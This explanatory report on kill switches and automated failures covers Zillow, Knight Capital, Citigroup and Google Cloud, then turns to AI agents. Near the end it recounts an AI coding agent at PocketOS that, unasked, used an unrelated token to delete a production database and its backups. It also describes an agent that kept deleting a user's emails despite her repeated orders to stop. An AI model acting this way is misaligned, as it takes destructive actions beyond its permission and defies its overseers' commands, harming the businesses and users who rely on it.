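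Zillow's forecasts had been too low and then too high. In the first half of the year, prices rose faster than its models predicted, so homes sold for more than planned. Encouraged by the first quarter's results, managers decided to buy more quickly. Price growth then slowed, and the company found it had paid too much. Some of the early profit had come from forecasts that were too low, so that profit was a poor reason to buy more homes using the same forecasts.

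Popular accounts of an algorithm that bought too many houses for Zillow leave out several human decisions. Software forecast prices, but a Zillow spokesman told CNN Business that the company used the Zestimate, its automated valuation, only as "a starting point" and also considered repair costs before making a final offer. Managers chose how fast to expand, and the finance chief, Allen Parker, admitted that they had overestimated how quickly the company could increase its capacity to handle homes. Former and current employees told the Wall Street Journal (*What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, 2021) that the company had disregarded internal concerns about overpaying.

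Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the homes Zillow bought were probably worse value than the average home it made an offer on. A company can therefore lose money on its purchases even if its pricing model is right on average.

### The homes Zillow had already agreed to buy

On 18 October 2021 Zillow announced that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and closings, the final step in a house sale (Michigan Public, 2021), and did not mention bad price forecasts. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) said that it would close its home-buying service because home prices were much harder to forecast than it had expected.

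Zillow acquired 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to a second report by Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) valued its inventory of homes at $3.76 billion at the end of September, up from $491 million nine months earlier. RISMedia reported that it then owned 9,790 homes and had another 8,172 under contract, so about 45% of the homes it had committed to were purchases still in progress. That share had probably changed a little by the day of the pause, 18 days later.

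The table shows that the pause had little effect on the number of homes arriving in the same quarter. The purchase and June stock figures marked "about" are calculated from the other numbers.

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 3,805 | 2,086 | about 3,100 |
| July–September | 9,680 | 3,032 | 9,790 |
| October–December | about 8,600 | 8,353 | about 10,000 |

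Zillow took ownership of only about a tenth fewer homes in the quarter when it stopped signing contracts than in the quarter before, because it kept its promises to buy them. Stock exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades, but no similar body will cancel a house sale because the buyer's forecast was wrong. Withdrawing would also have left thousands of sellers without a buyer, and some may have had a new home waiting.

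In the third quarter, Zillow wrote down the recorded value of homes it already owned by $304 million because it expected to sell them for less, after selling costs, than it had spent on them. It expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes that were under contract at the end of September.

All of the $304 million therefore came from purchases Zillow had completed before the pause, and most of the second amount came from contracts it had signed by then. By the November estimates, in-flight work accounted for up to 47% of the combined write-downs, compared with 10% in the invoice example.

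Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of $93 million, less than expected because homes sold for more than it had feared. It gave the total for the two quarters as $405 million, although the two published figures add up to $397 million. Even if all $93 million came from homes under contract in September, those homes account for less than a quarter of the total. After write-downs and spending on staff, interest and marketing, the home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

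The pause was still worth making. At the third quarter's pace, Zillow would have committed to buying about 1,600 more homes in the 15 days before it decided to close the service. The third-quarter write-down averaged about $31,000 for each home bought in that quarter, so 1,600 more homes at that average would have added about $50 million to the write-down. The actual saving was probably smaller because prices recovered, but the pause shows that a stop can save money even when people order it for a different reason.

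Zillow undid its purchases by reselling the homes. It sold 8,353 in the fourth quarter, compared with its forecast of about 5,000, at an average loss of $24,738 each before interest. These losses overlap with the write-downs, so adding the two would count some losses twice. The company took until the second half of 2022 to sell the rest. It also cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Correcting the model might not have saved the service. Mortgage News Daily's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down* quotes a letter to shareholders in which the company blamed the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that Zillow could have adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to assume such shocks would not recur. The service had to grow much larger to make a steady profit, and a similar forecasting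 error would then have cost far more.

A limit on total commitments would have taken effect before the pause. At the end of September, Zillow owned or had agreed to buy 17,962 homes. Selling them at the third quarter's rate would have taken nearly 18 months, yet its business relied on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. A circuit breaker could have halted new offers whenever homes owned and under contract exceeded six months of sales. Like the reordering rule in the can example, it would have to count purchases not yet completed. Even at the much faster fourth-quarter rate, the homes amounted to about six and a half months of sales, so they would have exceeded the limit even if it had allowed for Zillow's coming growth.

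### Starbucks and the return to manual counts

In September 2025, Starbucks introduced an AI tool called Automated Counting to count stock. The tool miscounted milk and syrups, and in May 2026 Starbucks retired it and went back to manual counts. There is no evidence that the miscounts caused the company to over-order.

Automated counting is easier to stop than automated purchasing. Once staff have counted the milk by hand, their figure replaces the wrong one. Any order based on a wrong count would need a separate check, but retiring a counting tool doesn't oblige a company to keep buying. Zillow had to keep buying homes for another quarter after it decided to stop.

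Manual counting is a good fallback because people tend to make different mistakes from software. An employee may count one carton too many on Monday and one too few on Tuesday, and the second count corrects the first. But a program that cannot recognise a carton will miss it every day until somebody changes the program, as in the can example.

Checking stock by hand is more practical for a café's milk and syrups than for a large store's full range, because there are far fewer products. If an employee can check ten products a minute, one pass through all 75,000 in Target Canada's database would take 125 hours. Individual stores may not have stocked all of them, but the estimate helps explain why staff found the work so laborious.

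While the automated tool is running, employees can check it by counting a random sample of products each week instead of the whole stock. This also keeps them in practice for when the tool is switched off. If the tool miscounts 5% of products, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one miscounted product. A sample of 60 raises the chance to 95% and takes six minutes at ten products a minute.

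## Knight Capital and the stop rules of financial markets

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had far less time to respond than Starbucks, which used its counting tool for about eight months before retiring it.

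The fullest account of that morning is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The SEC issued the order as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The server that kept the old code

Knight used a program called SMARS to split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send five child orders of 200 shares each. Stopping at 1,000 shares required a running count of the shares bought.

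An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, once had such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the count to an earlier stage of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would be unable to detect when an order was complete if anyone activated it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was to begin on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting, so that "yes" would now start the new function. Technicians copied the code to the eight servers in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed a server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

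At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about orders for pre-market trading. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, which referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Anyone who did might have been reassured, since Power Peg was supposed to be off. Even so, Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before the main losses began.

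When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. The 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS did not receive that information. The trouble came from two records that disagreed, as in the can example, but at Knight each faulty order produced about seven trades a second.

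### Ten million dollars a minute

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The $460 million loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty.

This average is only a rough guide. The duplicate payments in the invoice example added up in equal steps, but Knight's loss depended on the prices at which it later closed its positions, and its own trading had distorted those prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

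Suppose a firm buys a million shares at an average cost of $10.50, and its buying pushes the price from $10 to $11. If the price falls back to $10 before the firm sells, it loses $500,000. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its positions, enough to bring it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

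Knight's systems put trades they could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order into a holding account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace that morning, the unwanted positions would have exceeded that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders, so SMARS kept sending them.

The firm's main monitoring tool could not block orders either. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind during heavy trading, and its reports became inaccurate.

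Senior staff nevertheless saw a large volume of positions building up in the holding account when the market opened. Unlike the staff in the invoice example, they seem to have noticed the problem quickly, but they then spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause and trying to fix it.

### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while SMARS was still sending orders to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused more incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

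When software fails just after an update, going back to the previous version is often sensible, because that version worked the day before. But Knight's old code had been harmless only while nothing activated Power Peg. Removing the new code did not remove the flag from incoming orders, and the flag now activated Power Peg on all eight servers. If flagged orders arrived evenly at the servers, the share that went wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not give the time of the removal, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the loss came afterwards.

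Removing the new code could work only if that code was the cause. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and let the team investigate without losing another $10 million every minute. It would also have interrupted legitimate trading, since SMARS handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. But even if that interruption had cost Knight a hypothetical $20 million, this would only have equalled the losses from two minutes of the fault.

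The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident, and concluded that its technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The firm had missed an earlier chance to look for such gaps. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of test data to a recovery checklist. These were reasonable repairs to one system, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

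### What trading stops cancel and what they leave

American brokers already had to set hard limits on their orders. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. A broker with direct access to the market must have controls designed to block orders that would take it past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that appear to be duplicates. These checks must cover both single orders and orders sent over a short period.

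The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had assessed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a control could have blocked the excess orders even if nobody knew about Power Peg.

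If bad orders get through, a trading firm can use a kill switch to cancel those that have not yet traded. Under a Nasdaq rule proposal published by the SEC (2014), the exchange's kill switch immediately cancels all open orders under one of a firm's identifiers, with exceptions under certain other rules, and blocks new ones. The firm must ask for reactivation before it can trade under that identifier again.

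Nasdaq also describes a version that works as a circuit breaker. It triggers when the value of a firm's trades, and in some cases its open orders, exceeds a limit the firm has set. Orders the system has routed to other exchanges do not count towards the limit. On the main Nasdaq market, the switch also leaves certain late orders for auctions in place. According to the SEC, one exchange in the Nasdaq group still offered its kill switch as an option in 2019 and proposed letting members choose whether to cancel quotes, orders or both.

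Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means it must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue to which it is connected. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel some orders and leave others.

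The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine several switches and procedures, but a single decision must still be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, immediately.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues have their own kill functionality, which they can use when a member is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Venues can also cancel completed trades if their own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. A fault in a member's software, such as Power Peg, does not meet that condition.

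| Control | What it blocks or cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits under Rule 15c3-5 | New orders that breach a limit | Orders and trades that stayed within the limits |
| Nasdaq kill switch | Open and new orders under one identifier | Completed trades, orders at other exchanges, some auction orders |
| Article 12 kill functionality | Any or all unexecuted orders at all connected venues | Completed trades, and the algorithm itself unless the firm also shuts it down |
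| A venue's own kill functionality | A member's unexecuted orders at that venue | The member's completed trades and its orders elsewhere |

None of these kill switches would have removed Knight's positions. If Knight had triggered one after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million of positions, assuming they grew at the average pace. After 45 minutes it held $6.65 billion. In either case, it would have had to sell its unwanted shares and buy back those it had sold short, at market prices.

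Article 14 of the same regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Trading firms often hold positions that offset each other, so stopping only one side of a trade can cause a loss.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, describes a small case of this at Citigroup's London broker in May 2018 in its *Final Notice* (2024). A client wanted the broker to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to move the client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares of it in time for the closing auction, but they did not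 notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the broker lost $2.7 million.

The EU regulation also contains automatic stops. Article 15 requires firms to cap the value and volume of single orders and the number of messages they send. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on, much like the manual reset on a factory machine. With a sensible threshold, that rule would probably have stopped Power Peg early. Article 16 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event, and Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds.

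### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

An input error tested the limits on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader at the same Citigroup broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order software had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the 349 orders the software created were worth $444 billion in total, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

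The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, gives the sequence almost minute by minute. The trader checked the size of the sale before going ahead. But a data feed was down, so the software priced each unit at −1 and showed a total of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

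At 08:56 a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override, and this trader overrode them all without scrolling down. One soft block applied to the total value of the sale, but its warning gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

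The following table shows what happened to the orders. The values do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order software | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
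| All orders entered | 349 | $444 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the value of the mistaken orders, but they still let through about 3,400 times the amount the trader meant to sell. They applied to each order separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, below the value limit. In principle, 349 orders of just under $2 billion each, worth almost $698 billion in total, could have passed that limit.

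A hard block on the total would have stopped the whole sale before any order reached the market. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion at the time of the incident. The firm had not added a hard block to the London desk's software.

Citigroup avoided a far larger loss because the trading algorithm worked slowly, splitting the orders into pieces to sell over the rest of the day. At 09:07, a little over ten minutes after trading began, the trader looked at a risk screen, saw a large and growing position that should not have been there, and traced it to the order. After several attempts, the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30, three and a half minutes after noticing the position.

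By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, which was 0.3% of the value entered but 24 times the intended sale. The cancellation prevented at least $23 billion of further sales from the orders still free to trade. It also removed the suspended orders, which staff could otherwise have released. It did not undo the completed sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million, about $3.5 million per minute of trading, or roughly a third of Knight's rate.

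Monitoring staff did not stop the trade. The usual team had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of leave. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. It was phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why European markets were falling, with one broad index of European shares down just over 4% within five minutes. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team emailed about the orders at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

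In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, without following an order through all of them.

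Citigroup tightened its limits within two weeks of the trade. It cut the single-order limit from $2 billion to $250 million and set a hard block of $4 billion on the London desk's total. It also restored a control that suspends trading in a share when the price moves by 5%. Staff had raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, during the market turmoil early in the pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

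A $4 billion limit on the total still allows large mistakes. If a trader meant to sell $500,000 of shares but typed 500,000 into the units field, the sale would total about $3.8 billion. It would pass the new limit, although other controls might catch some of the orders.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Citigroup's trade coincided with a sudden fall in Nordic share prices, which led ESMA and national regulators to examine pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had such controls, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

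In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade mainly with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on their own servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

The FCA also found that some firms had not clearly recorded who was in charge of the controls, and that some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, so staff could lose minutes in an emergency finding somebody who is allowed to act. The FCA obtained formal attestations from two of the ten firms to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

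ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives non-binding guidance on the weaknesses that the EU review found. It advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they change its kill-switch logic or retrain a machine-learning component. Small adjustments also need monitoring, because a series of them can add up to an untested material change.

ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets the price or quantity of an order, even when a trader has to approve it, so a human approval step does not exempt a firm from the rules. Citigroup's experience with its final confirmation box supports this position.

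The briefing has a section on AI because firms now use it more widely in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. An explanation can help staff diagnose a fault, which Knight's team failed to do in time. A cap on order value works even when nobody can explain why the model placed the orders.

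Many firms buy or rent their algorithms. ESMA advises a firm that outsources an algorithm to keep an unconditional power to suspend or terminate it without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise, the time needed to stop the algorithm includes the supplier's response time.

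## Google Cloud's June 2025 outage

On 12 June 2025, a record with blank fields spread through Google Cloud within seconds and repeatedly crashed the service that checks customers' requests. Customers could not fix the fault themselves and had to wait for Google to do it. *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) lists Spotify, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

As in the drinks maker's case, software automatically acted on bad data, though no AI agent caused the outage. Google's engineers had a kill switch ready, which they called a "red button". Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces the company's incident report, which gives the time for each stage of using the switch.

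### A faulty record in every region

Google Cloud divides its data centres into regions. In each region, a program called Service Control checks whether a customer may make a request and is within its quota, the cap on how much it can use. The program reads these rules from a regional database. Google copies changes between the databases almost instantly, so that quotas are the same everywhere.

On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, which normally confines a fault to the first region. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares this to laying land mines across the regions.

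The change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and contained blank fields. Google's preliminary report called it an "invalid automated quota update", but the full report does not identify its origin. When Service Control read the record, the new code tried to use a missing value and the program crashed. It restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

During the outage, Google rejected outside requests to dozens of its products, although customers' existing virtual machines kept running. The affected products included Identity and Access Management, which controls who can use which resources. A company that relied on this service to revoke an AI agent's credentials may therefore have been unable to use its kill switch.

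### Forty minutes to apply the red button

The red button turned off only the part of Service Control that ran the new quota checks. The table gives the times from Google's two reports.

| Time since the crashes began | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers start investigating | Noticing |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and start preparing the red button | Deciding |
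| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to send out | Taking effect |
| Within 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and smaller regions start to recover | Taking effect |
| About 2 hours | All regions except us-central1, in Iowa, have recovered | Restarting |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | us-central1 recovers | Restarting |

Several of these times are upper limits, so the split is approximate. Google noticed the problem in 2 minutes and took another 8 to diagnose it and decide what to do. The button then took 30 minutes to reach every region, which was three-quarters of the 40-minute total. If we count until us-central1 stopped rejecting requests, this last stage took 150 of 160 minutes.

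The preliminary report says the incident lasted three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49. The full report gives a duration of 2 hours 40 minutes, which would put the end at about 13:29. The preliminary report may have included products that recovered after Service Control did. The last product to recover, a service for running AI models, was not back to normal until 18:18.

Google's engineers noticed the fault quickly because a crash, unlike an order for surplus cans, produces errors at once. The decision to use the button was probably easy too, since it would turn off a single set of checks. A button that worked instantly would have saved 30 minutes, compared with two minutes for noticing the fault instantly. In the invoice example, staff lost most of their time before they noticed anything, and Knight Capital's staff lost most of theirs looking for the cause.

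Google does not explain why the button took 15 minutes to prepare. It took about another 15 minutes to reach Service Control in every region, although the faulty record had spread to them in seconds. Engineers could design a stop that spreads as fast as the data, but a mistake in it would spread just as fast, so they would need to test it thoroughly beforehand.

Google's reliability engineers recommend such tests. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) says that a "Big Red Button" should be simple and easy to trigger, and that staff should practise recovery methods before an emergency. During a YouTube outage in 2016, a risky attempt to reduce the load caused further failures. On another occasion, an engineer prevented a major outage by unplugging the desktop computer that had submitted a dangerous change. That worked because the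 change had not yet spread, but on 12 June there were only seconds to do the same.

Google posted its first public notice at 11:46, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages*. By then the red button had reached every region. The notice was late because the outage had also taken down the system behind Google's status page. Google had a similar problem in 2017, when a fault logged out millions of users and its teams had planned to use Google's own chat and video services to manage the incident.

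Customers had to work out for themselves what was wrong. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that the software company received its first alerts at 11:06. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) records that the ticketing company traced failed checkout orders and payments to Google Cloud at 11:45, a minute before Google's notice.

### Why restarting overloaded the database

The red button removed the cause of the crashes without making them worse, unlike the repair that spread the fault at Knight Capital. In us-central1 and some other large regions, however, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the regional database they all read from, so those regions still could not recover.

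Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second, and 6,000 programs restart at the same moment and each send it a request. If the database works on all the requests at once, each takes six seconds. If the programs time out after five seconds and retry, none of them ever gets a response, although the database is busy the whole time.

If each program instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds before sending its request, about 600 requests arrive each second, which the database can handle. Engineers usually combine random delays with waits that grow after each failure, such as one second, then two, then four, a method called randomised exponential backoff. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* page recommends it to developers who use Service Control, but Service Control itself did not have it.

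Google's engineers had to manually limit how many copies could start at a time, and they sent some traffic to other databases. The company later promised to check that its systems use randomised delays.

Cloudflare, an internet services company that stored some of its data with an outside cloud provider, had similar trouble that day. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that errors continued as storage came back because so many services were refilling their caches (local copies of data) at once. Cloudflare is building a tool to bring services back gradually.

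Google restarted more cautiously after a power failure in its London region in October 2026. Google Cloud reports that power returned to the computer halls at 08:20 local time, but engineers checked the storage systems before they began letting traffic back in at 11:45. By then the fallback, which redirected work from the failed site, had overloaded neighbouring sites.

An ordering or payment process can have the same problem after a pause. If a company lifts a stop and releases three hours of queued payments at once, it may overload the bank's system or its own approval checks. The company can avoid this by releasing the queue in small batches.

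Recovery did not restore everything customers had missed, such as sales a shop lost during the outage. In *Google Cloud Services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*, Google community manager matthewnichols (2025) warned that customers might need to reload security data from 10:51 to 13:45.

### Releasing data in stages

After the outage, Google said it would release globally shared data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems. Congdon considers this the most important remedy, because Google had released the code in stages but not the data that triggered the fault.

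Suppose a cloud company has 40 regions. It sends a new record to one region and waits 15 minutes, then sends it to four more and waits again before sending it to the rest. The blank record would have crashed only the first region, and engineers who noticed within two minutes could have protected the other 39. A valid record would take half an hour to reach every region.

For that half hour, a customer could have different quotas in different regions. Hochstein wonders whether such inconsistencies will cause an outage. Some changes, such as blocking a stolen account, also cannot wait, so a company needs a faster route with stricter checks for them.

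The waiting time must be long enough for a fault to appear. If a drinks maker introduced a new label at one warehouse first, a 15-minute trial would find nothing, because the first miscount in the earlier example comes on day 3.

Google also promised to put important code changes behind feature flags, which are settings that turn new code on for a few regions or customers at a time. It said that with a flag, it would have caught this fault in testing. Hochstein asks how Google can know that, since the code ran in live regions for two weeks without trouble. The doubt is reasonable because a flag limits the damage only if the bad record arrives while the new code is on in only a few places. If Google had turned the code on everywhere by 12 June, every region would still have crashed.

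However, a flag might have let engineers turn off the code faster. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, estimates that flags could have shortened the outage by two-thirds. Congdon suspects that the team relied on the red button instead of turning the code on gradually, and concludes that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient".

In its preliminary report, Google also called for better handling of invalid data. A program can check each record before copying it and reject any with a blank required field, which would act as a hard limit on data. The program that reads the record can also check it and, if it is invalid, keep using the last valid version. It should not guess the missing value. If a stock system treats a blank count as zero, for example, it will order a full replacement without alerting anyone.

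In February 2026 a faulty configuration change again disrupted a checking service at Google, this time the safety filter for its Gemini AI models. Customers of its Vertex AI service received more errors than usual for nearly two hours. An automated alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the previous settings and added capacity. Google said it would add mandatory validation checkpoints to its release process.

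### When a failed check should block work

When a check stops working, a system can either let work continue (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* page tells developers to accept all requests if the quota check is unavailable. Quotas prevent overload and share capacity fairly, and most customers stay within them. Google deliberately sends developers' software a small number of errors so that the software does not come to depend on the check.

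On 12 June, a fault in a quota check blocked requests instead of letting them through, probably because Service Control does several jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Admission Control*, it also checks a caller's identity, permissions and billing status. The new quota code crashed the whole program, so these checks failed too, and ignoring all of them could have let strangers into customers' accounts. Google said it would split Service Control into separate parts so that it can skip a failed quota check and still serve requests.

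Cloudflare used both approaches during its outage. It had designed its login service to block anyone whose identity the service could not confirm, so every identity-based login failed. For Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, it used kill switches that let visitors through. While these were on, an attacker could have reused a valid pass several times. Cloudflare also had an emergency override for disconnecting its WARP network software, but it relied on the storage that had failed, so nobody could use it.

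Whether to continue depends on how much harm it would do to let a bad item through and how much it would do to delay a good one. Suppose one request in 1,000 exceeds its quota. Blocking all 1,000 would turn away 999 good requests to stop one that would probably do little harm.

Suppose a payment approval, by contrast, normally rejects one payment in 100, and the average payment is $200. Without the approval, the company loses an average of $2 for every payment it sends, assuming it cannot recover the money. Holding a payment for an hour costs almost nothing if the bill isn't due until next week, so the system should block payments until the check works again.

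The usual error rate may also be misleading, because the check may fail when the company most needs it. If the invoice agent is sending $2,000 of duplicates a minute and its $5,000 hourly limit fails open for 40 minutes, the company could lose $80,000 instead of $5,000. An intruder might also disable the check.

A system can sometimes reuse an earlier result while a check is down. Google Cloud's *Method* page for developers recommends reusing the results of Service Control's checks for 60 seconds in normal operation, and for much longer if the service returns errors. An earlier result would work to confirm that a supplier is on the approved list, but it would not show whether the company had already paid a particular invoice.

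If the daily comparison of deliveries with warehouse counts stops working, the drinks maker can compromise by letting the system order its usual 20,000 cans and requiring a person to approve anything above that. This keeps the shelves stocked in a normal week and prevents a miscount from increasing the order unchecked.

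## Two AI agents stopped too late: PocketOS and an OpenClaw inbox

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for running car-rental businesses. The deletion took about nine seconds, so it was finished before anyone could have reacted. Google's engineers took up to forty minutes to apply their red button, but doing so still helped because requests were failing the whole time.

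Two months earlier, another agent had started clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI safety. She sent it several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ended the program at the computer it was running on.

### A single request to PocketOS's hosting company

The fullest account of the deletion comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the firm's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

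To do this it needed a Railway credential, and it found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete live data. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, identifying the volume only by an ID. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which erased the live database and its backups.

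When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model composes such an answer afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises similar caution. The deletion request is better established. Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces it and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Some reports date the deletion to 25 April, but Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the 24th, which fits Crane's own timeline.

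Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, on Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild newer bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some recent customers who no longer existed in the database.

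Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster such as the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, so Crane was right about what he could see and restore, but Railway had another copy. That copy did not help the rental companies on Saturday morning. A business should rely on a backup only if its staff know where it is and have practised restoring it.

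### Why a stop button could not have saved the database

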